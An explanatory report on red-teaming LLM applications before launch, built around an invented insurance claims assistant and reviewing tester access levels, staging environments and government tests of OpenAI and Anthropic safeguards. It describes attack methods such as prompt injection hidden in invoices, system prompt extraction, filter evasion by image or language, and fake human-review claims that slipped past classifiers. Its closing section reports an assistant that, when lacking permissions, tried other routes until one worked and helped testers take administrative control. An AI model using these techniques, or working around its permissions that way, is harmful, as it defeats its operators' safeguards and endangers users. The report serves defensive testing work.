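# Red-teaming LLM applications before launch: tester access, staging environments and coverage

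## What is tested when an LLM application is red-teamed before launch?

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that responds to text with text. Before offering one to users, companies usually give it standing instructions, connect it to documents and databases, and add filters, a user interface and functions it can call. The whole system is an LLM application. Common examples are customer service chatbots, internal search assistants and programs that summarise medical reports.

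Red-teaming before launch tests the whole LLM application, of which the model is one part. Testers attack or probe the application to find out how it fails, adapting to what it does. The practice comes from information security, where organisations hire people to attack their own networks. Red-teaming before launch lets developers fix the problems testers find before they harm customers.

### One request through a claims assistant

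In this invented example, an insurer is about to launch a claims assistant. The insurer does not own the model but pays a provider to host it, and sends it requests over the internet. A system prompt, the developer's standing instructions that users normally do not see, restricts the assistant to the customer's own policy and claims. Retrieval, often called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), adds passages from policy documents and entries from customer records to the model's input, including attachments such as repair invoices. The model can also call two tools, which are functions that let it act outside the conversation. One looks up a claim, and the other refunds a customer up to £200 at a time without a human handler's approval. One filter screens the model's input and another screens its output. Apart from the tools, these are the typical components in the *Starter Kit for Testing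 LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

A customer writes that her insurer charged the £100 excess (the share of a claim she pays herself) twice on a windscreen claim, and she wants one payment back.

A customer's message goes first to the input filter, which looks for attacks and for sensitive data. The filter can let an attack through, or block an honest customer whose complaint resembles one. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) notes that if the model also accepts pictures, an attacker can get past a filter that matches forbidden words by putting those words in an image. IMDA reports that when the testing firm Vulcan attacked a manufacturer's internal chatbot, safeguards that held in English failed in Chinese.

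The application then joins the message to the system prompt and sends both to the model as one piece of text. Many of the security weaknesses of LLM applications start at this step. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), compares the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form. In both cases, data and instructions travel in the same channel. A user can therefore type an instruction that the model may follow instead of the developer's, an attack called direct prompt injection. The user may also try to make the model print the system prompt, which the Japan AI Safety Institute calls prompt leaking. The leaked text helps an attacker write better injections, and it exposes anything confidential that the developers put in the prompt.

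Retrieval now fetches the windscreen section of the policy and the customer's record. IMDA names two faults at this point that are easy to trigger. The retrieval component may return documents that this user has no right to see, or sensitive details that the question does not call for. A more serious threat is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the application reads, such as a web page, email or document. For example, a repair garage could write an instruction to the model into an invoice, in type too faint for a person to notice, and the insurer's staff could file the invoice in the customer's record. When she asks about her windscreen, retrieval places the garage's instruction in the model's input. A filter on the customer's message would not stop this attack, because her message is harmless.

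The model generates its next output from all of this. It may invent a policy clause, garble the record or follow an injected instruction. If all goes well, it outputs a request to look up the claim, which is text that names a tool and the inputs for it. The application's code, rather than the model, then runs the tool on the claims database and adds the result to the model's input. In a second round, the model outputs a request for a £100 refund. NIST identifies one danger in output that a program acts on without human supervision, and another in the loop, since each result from an untrusted source can introduce more hostile text.

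The harm a successful attack can do depends on the application's permissions. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that plug-ins with excessive privileges make a system highly vulnerable to manipulation. For the insurer, much depends on how the £200 refund limit is enforced. If the limit is only a sentence in the system prompt, an injection can override it. If the refund tool's own code enforces it, the tool will reject a £5,000 request from the model, but an attacker might still collect many £199 refunds unless the total is also capped.

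The output filter screens the reply for personal data and improper content. In applications where the model chooses and calls tools, IMDA notes, this filter may also check each tool call before it runs. A filter that checks only the text shown to the customer would act too late to stop a payment. The web page is also vulnerable if it runs the model's text as code, because an attacker who controls the text could then run code in the customer's browser.

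Testers usually sum up attacks like these in an attack success rate, the fraction of attempts that achieve a defined harmful result. If a team makes 200 attempts to obtain a refund that is not due and 12 work, the rate is 6 per cent. The rate means little without the definition, because a team that counts every written promise of an undue refund will report a higher rate than one that counts only money leaving the account. A model's output also varies from run to run, so an attack that fails once in testing may succeed later against live users. The Japan AI Safety Institute therefore advises testers to set clear criteria for success and a matching number of repetitions. The rate does not reflect the severity of harm, since a £5 loss and a £200 loss each count once. An assistant that refused every request would get the best possible score, zero. The companion measures that IMDA lists include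 how well the application does its ordinary job when nobody is attacking it.

### Why a well-tested model is not enough

The provider of the insurer's model has presumably tested it, but without seeing the insurer's system prompt, customer records or refund tool. The Japan AI Safety Institute says that organisations often use an LLM that runs externally, and that even if the model is secure and well tested, its security does not extend to the system around it. It therefore recommends red-teaming the whole system. Some of the ways the windscreen request could fail are outside the model. For example, if retrieval fetches the wrong customer's record, even a flawless model will summarise the wrong record.

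The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) also calls work on model safety "necessary, but not sufficient", based on a pilot with deployed applications. The foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms, and required them to test the application, not just the underlying model. The report gives two reasons. First, what counts as a failure depends on context. A hospital, for example, can tolerate far less made-up information than an internal helpdesk. Second, an application has more places where something can break, because the model works together with existing data, processes and systems. Data leakage illustrates both reasons. IMDA recommends public benchmarks for several other risks but none for leakage, because what an application can leak depends on the data it can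 reach.

The case for testing more than the model rests more on how applications are built than on measurement. The AI Verify Foundation did not seek the participants' test results, so its report has no count of failures that arose outside the model. In one case, Vulcan's test of the manufacturer's chatbot, retrieval made the answers more relevant but also created more ways for confidential material to leak. In another, Changi General Hospital's application summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up for patients. The original test looked at the final output. The testing firm Softserve also checked the facts the model had extracted against a correct version, and the recommendation against the one that the standard medical guideline's decision tree would give for those facts. Such checks can catch an application that is right by luck. As IMDA observes, an application can give a correct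 answer after retrieving irrelevant documents, and a tester who sees only the answer will pass it.

The provider's tests are still useful. NIST points out that a weakness in a widely used model can carry over into every product built on it, and IMDA treats the developer's test results as evidence of how likely a given failure is. IMDA also warns that fine-tuning (further training a model for a particular use) can weaken the safeguards those tests measured. An insurer that uses the hosted model unaltered has better grounds for relying on the provider's results, but only for the part of the system that the provider tested.

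### How red-teaming differs from other tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a fixed way of scoring the answers. IMDA likens it to an exam marked against an answer sheet. The insurer might put 300 questions about cover to its assistant and count the correct replies. Benchmarks are good at detecting failures that somebody has already thought of, and their scores let a team compare versions. They are poor at detecting unexpected failures and those that emerge in long conversations. Benchmark questions stay the same whatever the assistant answers, whereas a red-teamer who meets a refusal can reword the request, switch languages or try again six messages later.

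The line between red-teaming and benchmarking is not always clear in practice. The firm AIDX tested customer service chatbots built by Fourtitude, a systems integrator, by expanding 68 seed questions into 680 adversarial prompts and combining them with ten attack techniques. The AI Verify Foundation lists this under adversarial red-teaming. But IMDA's account of the test doesn't mention adjusting the prompts in response to the chatbots' replies, and without that the test is closer to a benchmark made of adversarial prompts. Automated red-teaming in the stricter sense uses a second LLM as the attacker, which writes a prompt, scores the reply and revises the prompt until the attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

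Penetration testers try to break into a computer system through its software, network or accounts. They might reach the insurer's claims database through an unpatched server, without using the model at all. Testers who send only hostile prompts would miss that server, and a conventional penetration test could easily miss the garage's invoice. IMDA therefore describes adversarial prompt testing as one part of cybersecurity assurance and recommends penetration testing alongside it. The Japan AI Safety Institute regards red-teaming of AI systems as conventional security red-teaming, extended to cover what is specific to LLMs.

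User trials give the application to a small group of early users, or compare two versions of it with real users. They reveal misunderstandings that an attacker would have no reason to cause, such as a customer reading "your claim is being processed" as a promise to pay. Trial users have little reason to try attacks such as forging an invoice, so trials are unlikely to show how the application handles them.

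Anyone commissioning red-teaming should settle what the term covers. IMDA distinguishes cybersecurity red-teaming, which covers more of the technology behind an application, from content red-teaming, which tests what the application writes. It uses "red teaming" only for the second, and includes harmless probing, such as confusing or unclear questions from an ordinary user. The same guidance covers indirect prompt injection elsewhere, but cautions that its advice does not replace cybersecurity testing. An insurer that ordered red-teaming in this narrow sense could receive a thorough report on rude or misleading replies that omits the permissions of its refund tool. The Japan AI Safety Institute's wider definition, which covers the entire LLM system, suits a product that can move money.

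### When it happens and who takes part

IMDA places its tests in the testing stage of software development, after the developers have built the main components and safeguards and before release. The Japan AI Safety Institute agrees that the first exercise should in principle precede release, but wants the red team to begin analysing risks during planning, because early changes take less work. Moving the refund limit from the system prompt into the tool's code, for example, is easier during design than a week before launch. The institute also advises scheduling time for repairs.

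In practice, some applications are tested after they launch. In the Singapore pilot, 16 of the 17 applications were already live when the testers started, seven of them in beta or with a limited group of users. Seven of the 17 cases included adversarial red-teaming. According to the AI Verify Foundation, many of the tests took the deployer and tester a combined 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, although a few took hundreds of hours.

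The people who plan and carry out the attacks need skill in attacking AI systems and often in conventional security too. The Japan AI Safety Institute requires them to be independent of the manager responsible for the product, and suggests using an outside firm if the organisation lacks the staff. That manager supplies information about the system, provides the test environment, judges the business impact of each scenario and fixes the problems the testers find. The group should also include specialists in the field of use. For the insurer, these would include a claims handler who knows how people pad invoices and a lawyer who knows what an insurer may not tell a customer. IMDA would add some of the intended users, who have a better sense of how a failure feels to the person using the system. Senior management is responsible for the exercise, and the owners of any connected system, here the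 payments system, need to know about it beforehand.

### Access, environment and coverage

Before testing begins, the insurer's launch team has to decide how much access to give the testers. They can see only what a customer sees (black-box testing), part of the design as well (grey-box) or the full design (white-box). The team also has to decide whether they will work on the live system or on a staging environment, a non-public copy that may resemble the live system closely or only loosely. Finally, it has to decide on coverage, meaning how many of the risks, entry points, techniques and conditions on its list the tests will exercise.

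A poor decision about coverage, tester access or the staging environment can undermine the other two. The team may plan to test for indirect prompt injection, but testers who do not know that invoices reach the model's input are unlikely to forge one. If they do know, but the refund tool is disconnected in staging, they can get the model to request a payment without finding out whether the insurer would have paid it.

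## What do black-box, grey-box and white-box mean for an application?

The terms come from software testing, where the box is the program and the colour describes whether a tester can see inside it. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) defines white-box techniques as direct analysis of an application's source code. Black-box techniques probe the finished program without knowledge of the code. Many tests use both, which the guide calls grey-box testing.

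Each approach misses some faults. White-box techniques tend to find defects in custom software more efficiently and at lower cost, according to Scarfone and colleagues, but reading code cannot reveal faults in the interfaces between components or mistakes made during installation and configuration. They recommend black-box techniques for testing those interactions and judging how well an application handles threats. An LLM application consists largely of components that pass text to one another. A programmer could read the insurer's retrieval code and its refund tool, find no error in either, and still miss that the model can pass an instruction in a garage's invoice from one to the other.

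The box colour doesn't specify where the testers start or who knows about the test. External testers work from outside the organisation's defences, usually over the internet. Internal testers work from inside, with anything from an ordinary user's privileges to an administrator's. A test is overt if the organisation's IT staff know about it and covert if only senior management does. Testers could therefore have read all of the insurer's code and still work from a customer account, without its security staff knowing about the test. Scarfone and colleagues note that when an organisation wants both external and internal tests, the external ones usually come first, because testers who already know the network's layout have an advantage that a real outsider would lack. The insurer could similarly give its testers only a customer account for the first few days, then provide the design documents,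 including the system prompt, and the code.

### Seeing the model and seeing the application

Unlike in a conventional program, the source code of an LLM application determines only part of what the application does. The insurer's code controls which records retrieval can fetch and whether the refund tool accepts a request. The text the model produces in between depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, which nobody can read as a programmer reads code. People therefore use "white-box" to mean either access to the inside of the model or access to the design of the application.

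Access to the inside of the model, or model-internals access, covers three things:

- the weights themselves
- the activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes as it processes an input
- the gradients, which show how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output.

A tester with access to gradients can run an automated search for text that pushes the model towards a forbidden answer, instead of guessing at wordings. If they have the weights, they can also fine-tune the model to find out whether it has harmful abilities that it normally refuses to use.

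A tester with access to the application's design sees the system prompt, the code, the permissions, the safeguards and a map of the data that the application can reach, but doesn't need the model's weights. If the £200 refund limit exists only as a sentence in the system prompt, the tester can write an injection aimed at that sentence.

The insurer can show testers its design but not the model's weights, because the model's provider holds them. So for an application, white-box testing is best taken to mean testing with the design disclosed, with any access to model internals named separately. A testing firm that offers "white-box red-teaming" of a product built on a hosted model can only mean access to the design. A research result about white-box attacks that use gradients is weak evidence of what the insurer's testers will achieve after reading the system prompt.

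"Grey-box" can likewise mean a partial view of either the model or the application. Some providers give a partial view of the model by returning the probability it assigned to each word it might have produced. A firm that discloses its system prompt but keeps its code private gives a partial view of the application.

### Where the taxonomies disagree

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is mainly about external audits of AI models, and it defines the three terms by the auditor's access to the model. Black-box auditors can send inputs and study outputs. Grey-box auditors also get some internal information, such as activations or probabilities. White-box auditors have the weights, activations and gradients, and can fine-tune the model. "De facto white-box" access is slightly more limited, because auditors can run any process on the model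 through an intermediary but cannot copy its weights.

Casper and colleagues call everything else outside-the-box access, including source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the findings of internal evaluations. In 2008, Scarfone and colleagues used "white-box" for tests that analyse source code directly. Suppose the insurer's testers read all its code and documents and then attack the hosted model through the chat window. They are doing grey-box testing by the 2008 definition, but Casper and colleagues would say they have black-box and outside-the-box access.

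Outside-the-box access is separate from the black-box, grey-box and white-box levels. An auditor who has only outside-the-box access can examine the developer's methods, data and code but cannot send the model test prompts, so it has to be combined with one of those levels.

Casper and colleagues object to relying on black-box access alone, partly because it prevents auditors from studying components such as input and output filters separately. If a forged invoice fails to produce a refund, a tester at the chat window cannot tell whether a filter removed the instruction, the model did not follow it or the refund tool rejected the request. The insurer needs to know which happened, because a filter that matched one suspicious phrase may miss a different wording, while a check in the refund tool's code would apply to any wording.

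*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) emphasises black-box access as the minimum any auditor should have, mainly because what an auditor observes by querying a system can be attributed to that system with certainty. Other kinds of evidence are less conclusive. For example, a record of the assistant paying a refund that was not due proves that it can do so, while a missing check in the code only suggests that it might, because another component could still block the payment. Black-box tests also leave proprietary code and data undisclosed, cost less than the alternatives, and still work after the developer changes the underlying technology.

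Cen and Alur accept that black-box access cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. To decide how much more access an auditor needs, they propose treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, sets the error rate that everyone will tolerate, and works out what evidence would overturn the presumption. As in law, the choice of presumption determines who carries the burden of proof. Suppose the presumption is that a certain kind of attack on the insurer's assistant succeeds at most 1 per cent of the time. If 12 of 200 independent attempts succeed, the auditor can reject the presumption without seeing the code. Queries can also refute a claim that the £200 limit holds on every route to the refund tool, but they are a poor way to establish it, so the auditor has good reason to ask for the code.

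Despite their titles, the two papers agree that black-box access is sometimes too little, but they differ on how much more is needed. Casper and colleagues want higher levels of access wherever an audit calls for more scrutiny. Cen and Alur think full access to the development pipeline is often unnecessary, because an auditing procedure meant to work at scale cannot be tailored to every system. That argument is good for a regulator with hundreds of companies to check, but much weaker for the insurer, whose testers have one application to study and can tailor their procedure to it.

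The Japan AI Safety Institute defines black-box, grey-box and white-box testing by what testers know beforehand, and applies the terms to each component separately. Testers can use white-box testing on a component developed in-house, but a commercial LLM basically allows only black-box testing. In the insurer's case, the refund tool would be white-box and the hosted model black-box. The choice can also vary by attack scenario, so testers might run one scenario black-box against the live system and another white-box in a development environment. An attack over the internet is normally tested black-box, but the institute allows white-box testing if the assumed attacker is an insider posing as an outsider, such as a former employee of the insurer who remembers the system prompt.

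This suits an application assembled from parts with different owners, and it is the most useful of the schemes for the insurer, but its labels are less precise. The institute uses "white-box" both for knowledge of a system's design and, where a firm runs an open-source model, for access to weights and gradients. It also treats grey-box testing as a special case of white-box testing, so testers who had read one page of the system prompt could get the same label as testers who had read everything.

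### Output testing and component testing

Unlike the schemes above, which sort tests by what the tester can see, IMDA sorts them by what the test examines. Output testing treats the application as a black box and checks whether its overall behaviour meets expectations. Component testing looks inside the pipeline, both to locate the cause of a bad result and to find faults even when the result is good.

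Testers can test a component in isolation, for instance by sending 500 messages straight to the insurer's input filter and counting the attacks it lets through. They can also compare the whole application with and without the component. Suppose 12 of 200 attacks succeed with the input filter on. If 60 succeed with it off, the filter prevents 48 of those 60, or 80 per cent, and other parts of the application stop the remaining 140 attacks without its help. If only 13 succeed with it off, the filter adds almost nothing, and the low success rate is due to the other defences.

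Such tests depend on what testers can operate as well as what they know. A team that has studied every design document but can only type into the chat window is limited to testing outputs, though it can use its knowledge to choose better inputs. To test the filter, the team needs a direct connection to it or a version of the application without it. An agreement that promises "full information" could provide neither.

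### What the insurer could give its testers

Since the labels are ambiguous, the insurer's contract with its testers should list the items they can access instead of just calling the test black-box, grey-box or white-box. The table lists the main items for the claims assistant.

| Item | Who holds it | What a tester can do with it | Risk of disclosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The insurer | Aim injections at its exact wording; find confidential details, and limits that exist only as text | A leaked copy helps attackers write better injections |
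| Tool definitions (each tool's name, purpose and accepted inputs) | The insurer | Learn what the refund tool accepts and try to make the model send unusual values | Attackers learn which functions move money |
| Code | The insurer, except for parts it buys from suppliers | Check whether the refund tool itself enforces the £200 limit | Trade secrets and ordinary software flaws become visible |
| Data map | The insurer, often in pieces across several teams | Discover that repair invoices reach the model, and forge one | Attackers learn where personal data is and where they can plant text |
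| Filter settings | The insurer, or the filter's supplier | Write attacks that fall just below the blocking threshold | Attackers can evade the filters until the settings change |
| Logs | The insurer for its own components; the provider for the hosted model | See what retrieval fetched, which tools the model tried to call and what stopped an attack | Real logs may contain customers' personal data |
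| Variants with safeguards switched off | The insurer can build them for its own filters and checks, but cannot remove the model's refusal training | Measure what each safeguard contributes | An unprotected copy could do real damage if it reaches live records or payments |
| Model weights | The provider | Search for attacks using gradients; fine-tune the model | Someone could copy the model; the insurer has no weights to disclose |

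The Japan AI Safety Institute would also include network diagrams, plug-in versions, limits on how often users can send requests, and the results of red-teaming by other organisations. Those results could partly make up for the missing weights if the model's provider shares what its own testers found. The institute warns that the terms of service for commercial services may limit access to logs, so the insurer should ask the provider about this early.

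The risks in the last column differ a good deal. Withholding the system prompt from hired testers protects little if an attacker can get the assistant to print it, and the insurer should assume that someone will. Real customer logs and unprotected variants need more care. The insurer could remove personal data from the logs or generate logs with invented customers. It could connect unprotected variants only to a dummy payment system.

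Contracts can reduce the remaining risk. The Japan AI Safety Institute advises an agreement with outside testers that covers the handling of confidential information and required security measures, bans subcontracting and allows audits. Casper and colleagues describe technical and physical arrangements for protecting models, some of which would also suit an application. For example, the insurer could let testers read its code on a computer in its office but not take a copy.

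### What official texts ask for

Casper and colleagues observed in 2024 that calls for audits often didn't specify what form of access auditors should have, and that companies had lobbied to limit access. They cite Google's 2021 claim to the European Union, which they call unsubstantiated, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as checking its inputs and outputs.

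The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deployment, according to the National Law Review. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. An assistant that decided claims for a public benefit would probably qualify. The memorandum legally binds only agencies, though it may affect their contractors, according to Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy*. An agency that buys a hosted application may have neither its source code nor its model. In practice it can then test the product only by querying it, unless its contract secures more access.

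The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not specify what that means in practice, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They report that external evaluators of the most advanced models often receive limited access to the model, limited information and little time. Any grading of access would need to treat these separately, because an evaluator with generous access to the model but only two days to use it may achieve less than one with a chat window and two months. The code is voluntary and is meant for companies that provide general-purpose models. Even if the insurer's provider signed it, the insurer's testers would not be entitled to see anything.

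Some laws go further for particular industries. Cen and Alur note that the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, gives researchers special access to data and systems. The insurer's claims assistant is not an online platform of that kind, and neither the American memorandum nor the European code applies to the insurer, so the testers' contract determines what they can see.

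## Do testers find more when they are shown the system prompt and the safeguards?

Showing testers an application's design takes staff time and could cause a leak, so the insurer needs a reason to think that informed testers will find more. OpenAI and Anthropic have both shown government testers how their safeguards work, and believe it helped. They are probably right, but neither company compared informed testers with equally skilled testers working blind (without inside information). The insurer can also learn some things from blind testing that it cannot learn from informed testing.

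### The shortage of time

Red-teaming exercises often last only a few weeks, whereas attackers can keep trying for as long as a product is online. Suppose one in every 5,000 hostile messages written without knowledge of the design would get an undue refund from the claims assistant. Testers who send 2,000 such messages have about a 33 per cent chance of getting at least one refund, while attackers who send 50,000 over the following year are almost certain to get one. If knowing the design raised the testers' success rate to one in 500, their chance would rise to 98 per cent. This example illustrates how knowledge of the design can compensate for a short exercise, although the tenfold improvement is invented and the calculation treats every message as an independent attempt.

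The improvement would come from choosing attacks that fit the application. A tester who reads in the system prompt that refunds above £200 need a claims handler's approval can forge an invoice stating that a handler has approved the refund. Without this information, the tester might spend days on attacks that had no chance of working.

Disclosure also makes a failed attack easier to interpret. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of defences against prompt injection and similar attacks, follows a convention that dates to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Evaluators assume the attacker knows how the system is designed, so that the result reflects the strength of the defence instead of the limits of the attacker. If the insurer withholds its design and every attack fails, it cannot tell whether the safeguards worked or the testers didn't know what to target.

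### The weak secrecy of system prompts

Attackers can sometimes get the system prompt themselves, which weakens the case for withholding it from testers. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gives two examples from 2023. Prompt injection exposed the full system prompt of Microsoft's Bing Chat, including its hidden codename, "Sydney". The entire prompt of Snapchat's My AI also leaked, including its content filters and rules of behaviour. The paper cites red-teaming by Swept AI, which has a commercial interest in the problem, but the evidence for these two leaks doesn't depend on the company's own tests.

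Researchers have since automated system prompt extraction. *Just Ask* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows only that a chat interface uses a language model, and who can only send text and read the replies. The researchers counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts with one technique produced stable text and different techniques produced text with a similar meaning. This check is reasonable when the real prompt is hidden, although a model could in principle invent the same plausible prompt every time.

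*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) used a capture-the-flag exercise, a contest in which an attacker tries to obtain hidden text. The eight-in-ten figure is the share of models that leaked secrets, so it does not show how often an attempt on the insurer's own assistant would succeed.

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, included system prompt leakage in its 2025 list of the top ten risks for LLM applications. It advises developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or rely on it as a security control.

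How much a leaked prompt matters depends on what an attacker can do with it. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) proposes a measure called adversarial utility, which is how much an extracted prompt helps a later attack, such as an injection that diverts the application from its task. If the insurer's prompt scored high, the company would have a reason to hide it from the public and an equally good reason to show it to the testers, since anyone who extracted it would get the same help.

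The argument from leakage does not cover details that the model never receives, such as the filter's blocking threshold, because an attacker cannot get them by asking the model. An attacker can estimate the threshold by sending many variants of a message and noting which ones get through, but testers lack the time to do this. The case for disclosing such details to testers therefore rests on their shortage of time and on Kerckhoffs's convention.

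Disclosure does carry risks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts the risks of outside access into seven categories, including model theft, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that continues after it should have ended. It also describes developers who restrict access out of security concerns and evaluators who lack the information they need. The report, written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project.

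The report concerns the most advanced closed models, and its most serious category, model theft, hardly applies to the insurer, which has no model weights to steal. The insurer is more likely to have problems with a copy of the filter settings on a tester's unprotected laptop, or a login that still works a year later. Hurel and colleagues base their controls on principles that include need-to-know access and a fixed end date. These two cost little and would deal with much of this.

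### What government testers found with inside access

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described their work with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Both companies took part voluntarily.

AISI's work with OpenAI involved the most disclosure. From May 2025 the institute attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in two products, GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and run code for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the testers received:

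- prototypes of safeguards that OpenAI had not yet released
- versions of the model with some guardrails removed
- OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse
- the chain of thought of its safety monitors, which is the text these models generate while deciding whether to block something.

OpenAI also switched off individual safeguards so that AISI could probe one part of the system at a time, and disabled account bans. AISI attacked, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI attacked again. The teams met about once a week until GPT-5's release in August.

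AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or by training its classifiers further. Some of the faults were in the product's configuration, which let harmful content enter or leave without triggering moderation. Testers with access to only the model would have missed those faults, however much they knew about it.

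OpenAI says that the inside access made the work more efficient and exposed failures that malicious users without it would find much harder to reach. That is a reason to give testers such access, but it also means that an ordinary attacker would have achieved less than the dozen reports describe. Towards the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, a single method that works across many forbidden requests. It also set off many moderation flags, and OpenAI expects it would have banned an outsider who did the same.

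CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, which helped its team understand the product's architecture. The team later attacked the released version and found two security flaws. Under certain circumstances, these could have let a sophisticated attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. The flaws were conventional software flaws, but to exploit them CAISI had to chain them with an attack that hijacked the agent. The chain worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. The team's mix of skills helped, since a tester who knew only software security or only language models could easily have missed half of the chain.

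Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI early versions of its constitutional classifiers, filters that detect attempts to get round a model's restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers also received details of how the safeguards fitted together, a record of known vulnerabilities, the list of prohibited requests, and models at every level of protection, from none to full. They could start with an unprotected model and adapt the attack as Anthropic added each defence.

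They could also see the classifiers' scores. Suppose a filter blocks any message that scores above 0.5, and a tester's rewording brings the score down from 0.9 to 0.6. An outsider would see only two identical refusals, but the tester knows that the second wording came closer to getting through and can continue in that direction.

The testers found that text falsely claiming a human had already reviewed the content could get past the classifiers entirely. They also encoded a harmful exchange in a way the classifiers did not detect, and Anthropic restructured the whole safeguard architecture instead of patching that one attack. Anthropic concludes that deeper access leads to more sophisticated discoveries. It does not say how many vulnerabilities the testers found or how long the repairs took, so its account is harder to assess than OpenAI's.

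The government bodies support the companies' accounts in general terms. The AI Security Institute says in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that non-public tools and details of the safeguards helped its evaluations. NIST confirms in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) that the work led to security improvements, but gives no figures. The companies and the government bodies all had an interest in presenting the partnership as a success.

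### How much of the credit belongs to access?

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the product, gives results for testers with different levels of access. AISI, which had access to the monitors' chain of thought and the policy text, found seven universal attacks over four rounds. Another 16 testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety used a pre-launch version of the ordinary web interface and made 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. The research organisation FAR.AI spent 40 hours over two weeks and found three partial vulnerabilities, which got past some but not all layers of defence.

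These were not controlled comparisons, so the difference in results could just as easily have come from skill, time or the system under test as from access. AISI's team specialised in attacking models, and it began on an older model with earlier safeguards. Even the group with the web interface was not fully blind, because its members had taken part in earlier biosafety exercises for OpenAI and worked from scoring sheets based on the company's own analysis of threats. The two groups' counts also measure different things, since each of AISI's seven attacks worked across many requests, while each submission from the other group consisted of one or more particular conversations. OpenAI resolved the 16 serious submissions either by fixing something or by deciding that the content was allowed.

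A controlled comparison would vary only what the testers knew. A company could recruit 20 testers of similar skill, choose ten at random to read the system prompt and the design of the safeguards, and give both groups the same application, goals and number of hours. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) reports a much smaller experiment of this kind, which used prewritten attacks instead of human testers. The researchers planted instructions that an AI agent would come across during a task, and varied whether the attacker knew the names of the user and the model. Correct names raised attack success by 4.1 per cent, and wrong guesses lowered it slightly.

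The effect is small, but the attacker received only two names, which are far less useful than the wording of a refund rule or the threshold of a filter. If false information can weaken an attack, as the result for wrong guesses suggests, out-of-date design documents might also weaken a test. The insurer should therefore check that the material it hands over describes the version being tested.

Some developers have also given inside information to automated attackers. In December 2025, OpenAI described one it had built for Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI trained the attacking model by rewarding it for successful injections. After each attempt on a simulated copy of the agent, the attacker receives a record of the agent's actions and its reasoning, which outside attackers do not see. OpenAI said the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming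 or in outside reports.

Google described a similar method for Gemini earlier that year. The application under attack returns the probability that an injection will succeed, and the attacking model uses this number to refine its next injection. A rise from 2 to 5 per cent helps the attacking model even if every attempt has failed. Both designs use the same principle as Anthropic's classifier scores, but OpenAI's account does not separate the benefit of seeing the agent's reasoning from the benefit of the training.

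### What blind testing measures

A blind test measures what a person with no inside knowledge can achieve in the time available, which can be a lot. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel et al., Microsoft, 2025) points out that attackers do not need to compute gradients to break an AI system, and that simple methods often work. In one case, instructions written over an image got a model to produce content that it refused to produce when asked in text. This is a good argument against spending heavily on access to a model's internals, but a weaker one against disclosing the system prompt, since reading a page of instructions for gaps is also a simple method.

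A testing firm's own account, published by Mondaq in July 2026, describes a much more serious result. The firm attacked an unnamed consumer assistant that could carry out everyday tasks for users. The testers gained full administrative control of the environment the assistant ran in, through the chat window available to any customer. They did much of this by asking the assistant for help. When it lacked a permission or could not open an outside connection, it tried other ways until one worked.

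The testers then found the assistant's safety rules in ordinary text files that its own account could edit, and they removed the rules. They also had an agent write an email containing a hidden instruction designed to hijack a second user's agent. They did not carry out the further attacks that the assistant had planned for them. The firm sells this kind of test, and outsiders cannot check its account because the product is unnamed.

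If the account is accurate, the testers did not need inside information to find a disastrous flaw in that product, and such information might even have distracted them. The firm observes that an agent can often do more than its product team intended, and design documents tend to describe what the team intended. The test was blind only briefly, though, because the testers were soon reading the safety files, which gave them information that a briefing could have provided at the start.

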